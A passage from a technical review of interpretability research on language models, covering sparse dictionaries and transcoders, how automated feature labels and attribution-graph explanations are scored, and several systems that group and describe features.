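Some of these pairs write nearly the same thing in different contexts, which Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. In a dictionary for Pythia-160M, one feature was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They were active 316 and 57 times in a sample, but only 7 times together. Adding either feature's direction to the model's activity where neither was active raised the same word's score by similar amounts, 0.56 and 0.61. A compositional explanation would barely distinguish the two features, even though they have different causes, and a list of sources would include the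 same influence twice.

### A dictionary for each purpose

One reply is that a dictionary is a tool and doesn't have to be unique. Leask and colleagues advise trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose similarly regard a dictionary's features as a useful way to divide up the activity, not as a list of the features the model uses. On this view, "Texas AND capital" and "capital of Texas" can both be good explanations of "say Austin". The first suits someone who wants to know how the network combines facts, and the second suits someone who wants a short list of sources.

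Choosing a dictionary for a particular task works when the task provides its own test, as steering does. It helps less with absorption, because a feature meant to detect deception should activate on all deceptive texts, even if the dictionary is useful for other things. Some researchers also hoped to list all of a model's features to check, for example, that it will never lie. A dictionary chosen for one task can't support a claim about everything in the model.

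### Agreement between dictionaries

Another reply is to trust only features that reappear across dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activity almost as well as an ordinary dictionary.

Agreement between dictionaries trained with different seeds helps rule out effects of a particular seed, but not errors common to all the dictionaries. Absorption is one such error, because it results from the sparsity penalty. Comparing what the explanations predict would be more informative. Removing the direction (1, 0) from the toy network's residual stream lowers the input to "say Austin" by 2 on the Texas question, whether the dictionary has "Texas", five versions of it or "capital of Texas". An explanation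 from any of these dictionaries should predict that decrease.

### Neurons as a fixed set of units

A network's neurons are already fixed, so starting from them would avoid the problem of seeds. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* makes a serious case for this. It found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons, with similar encoder and decoder vectors. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, these features accounted for 58–83% of all feature activations, though they made up a much smaller share of the dictionary.

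The neuron-like features were also the stable ones. In dictionaries of 32,000 features, 78% of the features shared between two seeds matched a neuron. A dictionary of a million features had only about 22,000 shared features, roughly the number of neurons in the layer if one counts positive and negative activations separately. The researchers also compared how the transcoder's output and the MLP's output respond to small changes in the input. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern, the whole transcoder and the neuron-like features alone both scored about 0.3, while the remaining features scored about 0.05. Since 0.3 is a modest match, this is better evidence against the remaining features than for the transcoder as a whole.

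Neurons are still not easy to interpret, however. They are about as clear as transcoder features at their highest activations but less clear at lower ones, and the "red" example shows that a transcoder can separate meanings that neurons mix. The researchers also looked for features that detect particular two-word phrases. They found a transcoder feature that really did this for 75.6% of 1,500 phrases, but they almost never found a neuron that did. Neuron-like features are also rarer in early layers.

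Explanations in terms of neurons may also be longer. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that about 100 dictionary features account for most of Pythia-70M's behaviour on subject–verb agreement, while about 1,500 neurons are needed to account for half of it. However, the circuits that researchers interpreted were smaller and reached a faithfulness of only 0.21, where 1 means reproducing the full behaviour. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* cites newer work by Arora and others, which used a different attribution method and found that in some settings neurons gave circuits as small and faithful as learned features did.

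Starting with neurons still requires some choices. The comparison treats each neuron as two units, one for positive and one for negative activations, and counts only the few dozen most active per token. Neurons also exist only inside the MLPs, so the residual stream, through which features in different layers affect one another, has none.

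## How are these explanations scored?

Someone who explains "say Austin" by "Texas" and "capital" claims both that these sources account for the target and that the labels fit, for example that the feature labeled "Texas" is active on text about Texas. Either claim can be true when the other is false, so each needs its own score. Researchers have had scores for labels since 2023 and have tested those scores quite thoroughly. Scores for sources are newer and mostly apply to a whole attribution graph.

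### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced simulation scoring in 2023 to check the labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. As Paulo, Mallen and colleagues describe in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), a language model receives the label and some texts, and predicts the neuron's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations $\hat a_i$ and the real ones $a_i$, over all tokens in all the texts:

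$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(\hat a_i-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat a_i-\bar{\hat a})^2}}.$$

The score depends on predicting activity on the exact token. Suppose that in the text "The capital of Texas is", the feature "say Austin" has an activation of 1 on "is" and 0 on the other four words. A model given only the label "text about the capital of Texas" would probably predict activity on "Texas". If it predicts 1 there and 0 elsewhere, the actual and predicted activations both have a mean of 0.2, and their correlation is −0.2/0.8 = −0.25, even though the label picks out the right text.

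Paulo and colleagues replaced the predicted activations with yes-or-no answers. They argue that a dictionary feature is active in so few contexts (less than 0.01%) that predicting its activations is mostly a matter of predicting whether it is active at all. In detection, the scorer, again a language model, gets a label and several texts and decides which texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the scorer decides whether they fit the label. The label for "say Austin" would do well in detection but badly in fuzzing, because the marked word would be "is", which doesn't fit the label. Paulo and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which a label names the right tokens but not the contexts they have to occur in.

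A common way to score the answers is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of activating examples that the scorer accepts and the share of non-activating examples that it rejects. Guessing gives 0.5. The score depends heavily on which non-activating examples one chooses, as the table shows for three labels for the "say Austin" feature. The table assumes that the scorer applies each label perfectly. The activating examples are questions that name Texas and ask for its capital.

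| Label | Random texts as non-activating examples | Questions about other states' capitals | Remarks about Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| "questions about the capital of Texas" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "questions about the capital of a US state" | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| "mentions of Texas" | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Random texts can't distinguish the correct label from the two that are too broad.

Detection also fails for features that are easier to describe by their effects. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model output words to do with reputation, although no simple description fits the texts that activate it. Its detection score was 0.6. For such features they proposed intervention scoring, in which the scorer reads text that the model wrote while researchers were changing the feature, and text that it wrote normally. The score is the average increase in the log-probability of the label $z$:

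$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{changed text}) - \log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\big].$$

Such scores are comparable only between interventions of equal strength, because a strong enough intervention makes the model produce the same output for every prompt, and that effect is trivial to describe.

### High scores for wrong labels

Bills and colleagues published labels for about 300,000 neurons. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels with a simulation score of at least 0.8. For each neuron, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put them into sentences. They also searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron and checked whether those strings fit the label.

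On average, 64% of the strings that fitted a label activated its neuron (the precision), and 50% of the strings that activated a neuron fitted its label (the recall). For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.56, compared with 0 for labels paired with neurons at random. The labels therefore contain real information, but they are wrong about as often as you would expect from a rough guess at a neuron's topic. Neurons with higher simulation scores didn't tend to have higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1), though all of these neurons had simulation scores of at least 0.8.

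Simulation scoring missed these errors because it tested each label on only five texts with the neuron's highest activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but is labeled "the years 2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", there is about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random texts contains it, so the wrong label will almost always get a perfect score.

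Huang and colleagues then tested the labels by intervention. In one example, they gave the model "The year after 2023 is" but set some neurons to the activations they have on "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons represent the year, the model's answer should change to 2001. On most tasks, changing neurons chosen by their labels changed the answer about as often as changing random neurons. Labels about numbers did somewhat better. Neurons whose activity correlated with the relevant words had much larger effects, but even then the researchers had to change hundreds of them, and they found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough. The problem may therefore be the choice of neurons as units as much as GPT-4's labels.

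### Four measures instead of one

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) responds to such results by measuring four properties of a label separately. It uses a language model to write test texts and to rate how strongly a text expresses the label's concept.

- Clarity is high if texts written to fit the label activate the feature more than random texts do. If $p$ is the probability that a fitting text has the higher activation, the score is $|2p-1|$, so chance gives 0.
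- Responsiveness uses the same formula, but for texts from an existing dataset that the language model has rated as fitting or not fitting.
- Purity is high if the texts with the highest activations all fit. Suppose three texts fit and they rank first, second and fourth by activation. The precision at those ranks is 1, 1 and 0.75, and the purity is their average, 0.92.
- Faithfulness is high if changing the feature makes the model write about the concept. With $R_0$ the share of outputs that express it when the feature is at zero, and $R_{\max}$ the largest share at any other setting, the score is $(R_{\max}-R_0)/(1-R_0)$, or 0 if this is negative. A rise from 10% to 40% scores 0.33.

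One feature in their study is active on the expression "under someone's belt" and has the label "belt". Texts about belts don't activate it, so the label's clarity is low. But the texts that do activate it contain the word, so responsiveness and purity are high.

The measures also rank labelling methods differently. Puri and colleagues compared four methods on a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B:

| Source of the labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
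|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating texts, with a prompt tuned using FADE | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Activating texts, existing public labels | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Word statistics of the activating texts | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Tokens that the feature promotes | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

The labels from promoted tokens are the most faithful and the least clear, as expected if input and output meanings differ. A low faithfulness score is therefore not a reason to reject a label that only describes inputs. The measure also misses features that suppress a concept, as Puri and colleagues acknowledge. In the third row, simple counts of distinctive words did about as well as the existing labels from a language model, which is less encouraging for automated labelling.

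They also compared simulation scores with their own measures on neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The 10% of neurons with the highest simulation scores were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. Other researchers have begun to report several measures together. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), for example, writes labels in a structured language and evaluates them with detection, fuzzing and the FADE measures.

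### High scores without the label

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) shows that a scorer can often do well without the label, contrary to what all these methods assume. Neuronpedia, a public website of dictionary features and their labels, stores the results of past fuzzing runs, and Chen analysed 1,001 of them for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. The software cuts each activating example to 17 tokens around the feature's strongest activation, which is on the middle token in 91.3% of cases. As a result, the marks in activating examples almost always include the middle token, while those in the other examples almost never do.

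A rule that outputs "yes" whenever the middle token has a mark reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, and a rule that uses only the number of marks reached 0.969. The language models that scored the same examples using the labels reached 0.838.

Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code and had to infer which version Neuronpedia had used. If the marks in non-activating examples were at random positions instead, the middle-token rule would score 0.880, and its advantage over the language models would no longer be clear. The rule that counts marks doesn't depend on their positions, so it is stronger evidence. Neither result shows that the language models took the shortcut. When the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer, the models rarely gave the same one, but there were only 16 such examples per model.

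Simulation scoring has a similar weakness. GPT-4's predictions for 400 of the neurons that Bills and colleagues labelled have an average correlation of 0.160 with the real activations. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five most activating texts first, and a rule that predicts activity on every token of those five texts scores 0.227. GPT-4 had no access to this order. Knowing which texts activate a neuron, without knowing which tokens do, can therefore be enough to score higher than GPT-4 did.

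Chen then built test texts with the strongest activation at a random position. A commercial model called Jev had an average correlation of 0.331 on these texts when given the correct labels and 0.013 when the labels were shuffled among the features. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 and 0.019, so the labels do help a scorer. Jev had averaged 0.478 on Neuronpedia's examples for the same 49 features, but those texts were also shorter and included fewer non-activating ones. The ranking of the features changed less, with a rank correlation of 0.732 between the two sets, and a preregistered test did not show that the shortcut distorts the ranking. Comparing features scored with the same software may therefore be reasonable, but a score means little on its own.

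Comparisons across studies are riskier still. Chen cites *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), which found that settings such as the choice of corpus and examples affect scores more than the design of the dictionary does. Chen also cites Heap and others, who found that automated scores are good even for dictionaries of transformers with random weights, so a good average score is weak evidence that a dictionary has captured something the model learned.

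### Do better labels mean better steering?

A label score could still be useful if it predicted how well features work in practice. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested this for steering, which means adding a feature's decoder vector to the residual stream to change what the model writes. They trained 90 dictionaries for three open models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by a language model's accuracy in detection. To score steering, a language model gave the output separate ratings from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is low if any one of them is low.

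The two scores had a Kendall's tau of 0.298, which means that, ignoring ties, they ranked about 65% of pairs of dictionaries in the same order and 35% in the opposite order. The correlation was strongest in the sparsest dictionaries, with a tau of 0.54 at about 50 active features per token, and had disappeared at about 500.

Wang and colleagues also selected the features that, when amplified, most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This improved steering considerably. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, the score rose from 0.133 to 0.328 out of 2. The tau between a dictionary's interpretability and its improvement was −0.069, which is indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that interpretability matters even less for the features that steer best, but this tau concerns the percentage gain from selection, not the steering score afterwards. A dictionary that steers badly at first has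 more room to gain, so interpretable dictionaries could still steer better after selection. The first result is better evidence, and it suggests a weak but real link. Both results compare whole dictionaries, so they don't show whether a feature with a good label steers better than its neighbour with a bad one.

### Replacement and completeness

A label score doesn't measure whether the cited sources account for a target. The two main scores for sources come from the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, and both measure how much influence runs through features rather than error terms.

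Both use the edges as scaled for pruning, so that those into each node add up to 1. If $\epsilon_t$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes from error terms, and $w_t$ is the node's influence on the output, then

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,(1-\epsilon_t)}{\sum_t w_t}.$$

The replacement score is the probability that a path traced back at random from the output ends at a token of the prompt rather than at an error term. Each step goes back to one of the current node's sources, chosen with probability equal to that source's share of the node's input.

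Suppose the toy network has three steps: from the prompt's tokens to "Texas" and "capital", from those two features to "say Austin", and from "say Austin" to the output. If error terms supply 20% of the input at every step, completeness is 0.8 but replacement is 0.8³ ≈ 0.51.

This probably explains much of the gap in replacement scores between the two kinds of transcoder on the sentence from the patent document. The cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while the per-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37. On another prompt, the average path from a token to the output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer transcoders. Raising each completeness score to the power of the matching path length gives 0.60 and 0.40, close to the replacement scores. The match is only suggestive, because the path lengths and the scores come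 from different prompts.

Both scores can also rank dictionaries differently than reconstruction error does. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* reports that features trained to describe a whole conversation turn scored better than ordinary features averaged over the turn afterwards, although their error on single tokens was slightly higher (0.167 against 0.162).

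Neither score measures how well a single feature is explained. Completeness is an average weighted by influence on the output, so if "say Austin" has 2% of the total weight, completeness can be 0.98 even when only error terms activate that feature. The replacement score is calculated starting from the output and may hardly depend on "say Austin".

One could adapt both scores by starting from the target instead of the output. Even then, a score of 90% would not mean that the features account for 90% of the target's activation. In the toy network, a 10% loss in the sources lowered the activation by 40%.

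The scores also don't measure whether features are grouped sensibly into supernodes. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses Neuronpedia's versions of the scores, which count only influence that runs through grouped features. Leaving out important features lowers these scores, but grouping features badly doesn't, and putting every feature into one supernode would give the highest possible score. Ameisen and colleagues leave readers to judge whether their groups make sense.

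### One explanation, several verdicts

The scores measure different things, so the same explanation can get opposite results from them. The table compares four explanations of "say Austin" on the toy network's four original inputs. In the last column, a reader who knows only the sources' labels predicts when the target will be active. The last row is for a version of the network in which the residual stream carries the target forward from an earlier layer.

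| Explanation | Correlation with the target | Share of the target's activation lost by ablating the sources | Balanced accuracy of predictions from the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, with the label "question about a US state's capital" | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| "Texas" AND "capital", both with the label "places" | 1 | 100% | 0.67 |
| "Texas" AND "capital", with correct labels | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| The same feature one layer earlier, with a correct label | 1 | 100% | 1 |

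E has a perfect correlation and a precise label but no causal effect. The explanation in the second row lists the right causes, and ablating them removes the target entirely. But the label "places" also fits the remark on Dallas and the question about France, so the reader wrongly expects the target to be active on two of the three inputs where it is off. Averaging the columns would give this explanation 0.89, even though a reader can't use it. The copy in the last row passes every test, but the reader still has to explain the copy, which is one layer earlier.

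### What to compare a score with

A score is hard to interpret until one knows what a useless explanation would get. For labels, the obvious comparison is with labels shuffled among the features, together with the best rule that ignores labels altogether. For sources, it is the same number of other features that were active on the same input, preferably with similar activations. Some published scores come with a comparison of this sort:

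| Score | Result | Comparison | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, F1 of one neuron's label | 0.56 | Label paired with a random neuron | 0.00 |
| Huang and colleagues, F1 of a classifier trained on 16 neurons with similar labels | 0.73 | Classifier trained on 16 random neurons | 0.69 |
| Chen, simulation by Jev on new texts | 0.331 | Shuffled labels | 0.013 |
| Chen, stored fuzzing runs | 0.838 | Rule that only counts marks | 0.969 |
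| Puri and colleagues, responsiveness | 0.78 | Word statistics | 0.72 |
| Ameisen and colleagues, replacement on one prompt | 0.61 | Separate transcoder per layer | 0.37 |

The second row shows why this matters. An F1 score of 0.73 is higher than 0.56, but training a classifier on any 16 neurons accounts for nearly all of it. The last row's comparison is with separate transcoders, a serious alternative, so it shows which method is better but not what score a transcoder with meaningless features would get. Ameisen and colleagues compared influence with simpler measures for effects on the output, but not for the correlation of 0.72 among hidden features.

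None of these comparisons uses the same feature one layer earlier. For a score of sources, that comparison may be the most revealing, because this earlier copy is often the best predictor. It makes more sense to report the copy's score separately, exclude the copy from the sources, and measure how much the other sources account for. They shouldn't have to predict better than the copy, because "Texas" and "capital" could predict "say Austin" less accurately than its copy and still explain more.

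An example from Ameisen and colleagues shows that a good score can hide a lot of copying. Their model had to complete the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to". With separate transcoders, the graph contained a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer, which shortened the explanation. But it also hid a set of Copenhagen and Denmark features that activated one another across layers. If the original model also has these interactions, the shorter explanation leaves out part of how the model reached its answer.

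## What do automated systems produce in practice?

Five recent systems automate parts of this work, but none does quite what Sharkey asked for. None takes a target feature and returns a description that names its source features. CircuitLens uses the source features to sort the texts on which the target is active, but leaves the sources out of its description. The other four divide a graph's features into supernodes, so a reader can see which supernodes feed into a feature's supernode, but not how their contributions combine.

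### CircuitLens

*Circuit Insights* introduces CircuitLens for features that depend on context, which its companion method WeightLens handles badly. CircuitLens starts with 100 texts on which the target is active, sampled from all levels of activation. For each text, it calculates which transcoder features contributed to the target, and which attention heads brought in information from which relative position. It drops contributors that appear in only a few of the texts. If $S_p$ and $S_q$ are the remaining contributors for two texts, their similarity is

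$$J = \frac{|S_p \cap S_q|}{|S_p \cup S_q|}.$$

Suppose the "say Austin" feature is active on two texts. On the question about Dallas, its contributors are "Texas" and "capital". On a recipe from the capital of France, its contributors are "capital" and the recipe feature. The texts share one of three distinct contributors, so their similarity is 1/3. A clustering algorithm then groups texts with similar contributors.

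A language model describes each group separately. CircuitLens masks every word in the texts except those that activated the target or contributed strongly through attention. It can also show the language model the words that the target helped to produce. The language model doesn't receive the labels of the source features. Finally, it merges the group descriptions into one sentence of fewer than 30 words.

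Masking can reveal a pattern that isn't apparent from the activating words. For example, one feature in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is active on various nouns that seem to have little in common. The contributions through attention come from words like "the", "this", "former" and "latter", or from an earlier mention of the same thing. So the feature seems to respond to things the text has already introduced or marked as definite.

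Grouping helps when a feature has several meanings. The texts for one feature in layer 21 fell into three groups. In one group, the feature helps produce the names of body parts, and its contributors include features for the anatomy of arms, for diseases of joints and bones, and for the word "our". In another, the contributors respond to dashes and hyphenated expressions. These lists are the closest that any of the five systems comes to explaining one feature in terms of others, but the researchers compiled them themselves for a case study. Three other contributors appeared for most of the texts, and the researchers couldn't interpret them.

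The evaluation used the FADE measures of clarity, responsiveness, purity and faithfulness. The table gives averages over the ten layers of Gemma 2 2B in the study. The CircuitLens descriptions are the versions that include output words.

| Source of the descriptions | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLens, 2.3 billion tokens, highest activations | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
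| Activating examples alone, same data | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| CircuitLens, 24 million tokens, all activation levels | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| The same, with words from WeightLens added | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Existing public labels | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.61 |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison. Descriptions that used circuit information were much better at specifying text that activates the feature, and slightly better on the other two measures. But the masking, grouping and prompt all changed together, so the comparison doesn't show how much the source features contributed. With the small dataset, the descriptions were no clearer than those from activating examples, and worse on the other measures. That dataset was about a hundredth of the size, but part of the drop may come from the purity measure, which rewards labels that fit the strongest activations. With the small dataset,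 CircuitLens deliberately sampled weaker activations too. Faithfulness was below 0.04 for every method in the table, which the researchers attribute to redundancy between features.

The number of groups is also an unreliable measure of how many meanings a feature has. The average was 1.05 groups per feature in layer 0 and 4.5 in layer 7, but the count depends on how similar two texts must be to count as neighbours. For a feature that responds to colour words, CircuitLens's default setting separated texts about white clothes from texts about green or black containers, and left one about a grey mouse as an outlier. A looser setting put them all in one group, which gave a clearer description.

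Analysing the inputs of 1,000 features takes about 8 hours on one A100 graphics processor, after a one-off 5 hours to store the activations. At that rate, 26 layers with 16,384 features each would take about 3,400 hours. Tracing effects on the next 15 output words would add 12 hours per 1,000 features.

### ADAG

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that labels rely too much on the text near a feature's strongest activation and on the words it promotes there. They tested this in Llama 3.1 8B, using 128 random MLP neurons per layer as the features. They found the texts that activated each neuron most and traced those activations back to individual tokens. The eight preceding tokens were enough to explain the activations only in the first three layers. Effects can also be distant, since more than half of the time the layer 0 neuron that contributed most to the next token was at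 an earlier position in the text.

ADAG therefore describes a feature by its attribution profile, which covers the whole prompt. One part of the profile has a number for each token $k$ in the prompt, and the other has a number for each candidate output token $j$:

$$\text{input}_k = x_k \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_k}, \qquad \text{output}_j = m\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial m}.$$

Here $m$ is the feature's activation, $x_k$ is the token's embedding and $y_j$ is the output token's score. The calculation holds the attention shares fixed, as in an attribution graph.

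To group the features, ADAG compares their profiles on every prompt where both are in the graph. Let $a_c$ be the cosine similarity of two features' input numbers on prompt $c$, and $b_c$ that of their output numbers, with negative values set to zero. Their overall similarity is

$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{|C_{ij}|} \sum_{c \in C_{ij}} \frac{2\,a_c\,b_c}{a_c + b_c},$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the set of shared prompts. If there are none, the similarity is 0.

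The score for two neurons is the harmonic mean of their input similarity and output similarity, so a pair with similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. Neurons that respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions therefore stay apart. When Arora and colleagues divided the neurons for questions about capitals into 64 groups, almost no pair within a group had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10–23% of pairs under three standard clustering methods. The groups still weren't clearly separated, with a silhouette score of 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the researchers had to choose the number of groups themselves.

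One language model describes the tokens that a group of features depends on, a second describes the outputs the group affects, and a third summarises the two descriptions. None of the models receives information about other features. A description of "say Austin" could mention the words "Dallas" and "capital", but not the "Texas" feature that lies between "Dallas" and "say Austin". The connections between groups appear only in the finished graph.

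This approach could even hide the step through "Texas". In the toy network, the "Dallas" and "Texas" features both depend on the word "Dallas" and both help produce "Austin", so their profiles on that question would be nearly the same. ADAG did produce a group called "Dallas Texas", whereas researchers who had previously sorted the same circuit by hand kept the city and the state separate.

Those eight handmade groups were also used to test the labels. A human expert and ADAG's language models described each group from the same examples, and a simulator predicted the group's profile from the descriptions. The scores are correlations between the predicted and actual profiles.

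| Groups | Inputs, human label | Inputs, automatic label | Outputs, human label | Outputs, automatic label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 0.779 | 0.774 | 0.648 | 0.812 |
| The three "say" groups | 0.688 | 0.566 | 0.591 | 0.724 |
| The other five | 0.833 | 0.898 | 0.682 | 0.864 |

The expert and the automatic labels tied overall on inputs, but the expert did better on all three groups that promote a word and worse on four of the other five. For "say Austin", one of the three, the expert scored 0.665 and the automatic label 0.437. It is harder to describe what activates groups that promote a word, and an explanation in terms of other features would help most with them. Each automatic label was also the best of 20 attempts, selected by the same score, an advantage the expert didn't have. The automatic labels' lead on outputs is large enough that this selection may not explain all of it,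 but one expert and eight groups are too few to establish a general result.

### Grouping features by their labels

The simplest system groups features without using the connections between them. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026), GPT-5 mini labels each feature in a graph of Gemma 2 2B from five activating passages and the tokens the feature promotes and suppresses. It then uses the labels to sort the 50 most influential features into named supernodes, assigns the remaining features in batches of 50, and finally merges, renames or removes groups. Its input also includes the prompt and Gemma's three most likely next tokens, but not the features' layers, positions or influence on one another.

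Automated annotation costs 3–6 cents for a graph with about 80 features and 61 cents for one with about 585. A researcher needs one to two hours to annotate a graph fully.

Patel and colleagues compared the groups with those in 15 graphs that people had annotated. They also had a language model write a description of each group and use it in two tests. In the first, the model had to pick the group's only member from ten feature labels. In the second, it had to pick from ten texts the five that activate members of the group.

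| Groups | Finding the member | Finding the texts | Features per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 4.9 |
| Automatic, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 4.0 |
| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 26.4 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |

The automatic groups do better at finding the member, but this test favours them. GPT-5 mini formed the groups by comparing labels, so the labels in a group tend to match. A person may group two features because they play the same role in the graph, even if their labels differ, and the test would penalise that choice. The wrong options also come from ungrouped features. Once the system has sorted every relevant feature, the leftovers are presumably easy to reject, which may explain part of the rise from 80.8% to 93.4%. Finding the texts is a fairer test because it doesn't use the members' labels directly, and there the human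 and automatic groups are about equal.

To test whether the groups include the steps that matter, Patel and colleagues wrote 100 prompts asking for the capital of the state or country that contains a certain place. In 97 graphs, the system found a group for the intermediate step, such as "Texas". In two others, the relevant features were present but the system missed them, and the last pruned graph contained no such features.

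GPT-5 mini could have derived these groups from the prompt and the fact that Dallas is in Texas, which it presumably learned in training. It was instructed to take names from the features' labels, but the steering check is better evidence that the names fit. Setting the features in the intermediate groups to zero made the correct answer less likely, and doubling their activation made it more likely, whether or not Gemma had originally answered the prompt correctly. The groups therefore affect the answer as their names suggest, although the check measures only the final output, not the effect on features like "say Austin".

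Labels can also describe a meaning that is irrelevant to the prompt. In the graph for the Dallas question, one feature was labeled "capital (economics)" because its activating passages were about loans and capital markets. On this prompt, it presumably responded to the word "capital" meaning a seat of government. The instructions group such features under "capital (general)".

The method failed on arithmetic, where Patel and colleagues found the groups too coarse to capture the known structure. Haiku, for instance, computes the last digit and the size of a sum on separate paths. If the features on both paths were all labeled "numbers", a system that reads only labels couldn't tell the paths apart. Plotting each feature's activation over many sums might reveal the difference, but five passages are unlikely to.

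Automated annotation also makes it practical to search for interesting graphs. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia, had GPT-5.4 rate them, and read the ten most promising. They considered two of these interesting. In one, the text describes a highway that begins to follow "the North", and Gemma continues with "Fork". Features for rivers were active even though the text doesn't mention water, and further sampling produced "Fork of the Flathead River". The researchers suggest that Gemma was planning ahead, which is reasonable, but the river features might simply reflect that "North Fork" is usually the name of a river.

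### Grouping features by their behaviour

Researchers can also test features on prompts similar to the one in question, instead of trusting labels from a general body of text. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) have a language model write four or five such prompts for each graph, then record where each feature is most active. Fixed rules assign each feature a role and a name. A feature that peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of the prompts is named after that word. A later-layer feature that peaks on words like "is" and "the" just before "capital" is named "Say (capital)". No language model interprets the results, so a researcher can trace every decision to a threshold. The description of a feature again doesn't mention other features, which appear only in the graph.

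On the Dallas prompt, an automated system put 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups, with a completeness score of 0.83. The human-annotated graph put about 21 features into five groups and scored 0.70. Completeness rises with the number of features grouped, so these scores are weak evidence of which grouping is better.

Intervening on the features gave a better comparison of the automatic and human groups. For prompts about each of the 49 states other than Texas, the researchers suppressed that state's features, amplified the Texas features, and checked whether the answer changed to "Austin". It did for 40 states with the automatic groups and 38 with the human groups. It never did when the researchers shuffled the human labels among the features. Amplifying the 100 features with the most influence on the output produced "Austin" for only 6 states.

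Some of this gap comes from the procedure. For the labelled groups, a state counted as a success if any of seven combinations of groups worked, while the 100 most influential features were tried in only one combination. Per combination, the success rates were 30.1% for the automatic groups, 26.2% for the human groups and 12.2% for the most influential features. The labels still help, but less than the first comparison suggests. Runs with the human groups amplified about 4 features, compared with 97 for the automatic groups, so most of the features in the automatic groups may be unnecessary for changing the answer.

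The swaps also showed that some labels were too coarse. When Birardi and Paulo amplified the features for Kansas, Gemma sometimes output Hutchinson, another city in Kansas, instead of the capital, Topeka. At least one setting produced the intended capital for 72.8% of state pairs. For questions about who painted a picture, the figure was 18.9%.

Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, group features by the contexts in which they are active. They represent each context by the model's activity at that token in all layers, and weight it by the feature's activation. The distance between two features is the lowest cost of turning one set of weights into the other:

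$$D(i,j) = \min_{\pi} \sum_{p,q} \pi_{pq}\, C_{pq}.$$

Here $C_{pq}$ is the distance between contexts $p$ and $q$, and $\pi_{pq}$ is the weight moved from $p$ to $q$. For example, if one feature is equally active in two contexts and another is active in only the first, half the weight has to move, and $D$ is half the distance between the contexts.

The system then groups features that are close together. A language model tested the groups by describing half of a group's features and using the description to pick out the rest. When the system divided 50 features into five groups, it scored 0.605 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.688 in GPT-2 small. Grouping by a language model scored 0.582 and 0.654, and grouping by the similarity of decoder vectors scored 0.519 and 0.690. The system's advantage is therefore modest and depends on the model.

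The distance may be more useful for features that are hard to put into words. Cao and colleagues plotted the activation of number features over all 100 sums of two digits and asked volunteers which method had found the best match for each feature. The volunteers clearly preferred the matches found with this distance. But the distance depends only on when features are active, so features that are active on the same texts will be grouped together even if their effects differ.

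### One circuit in five forms

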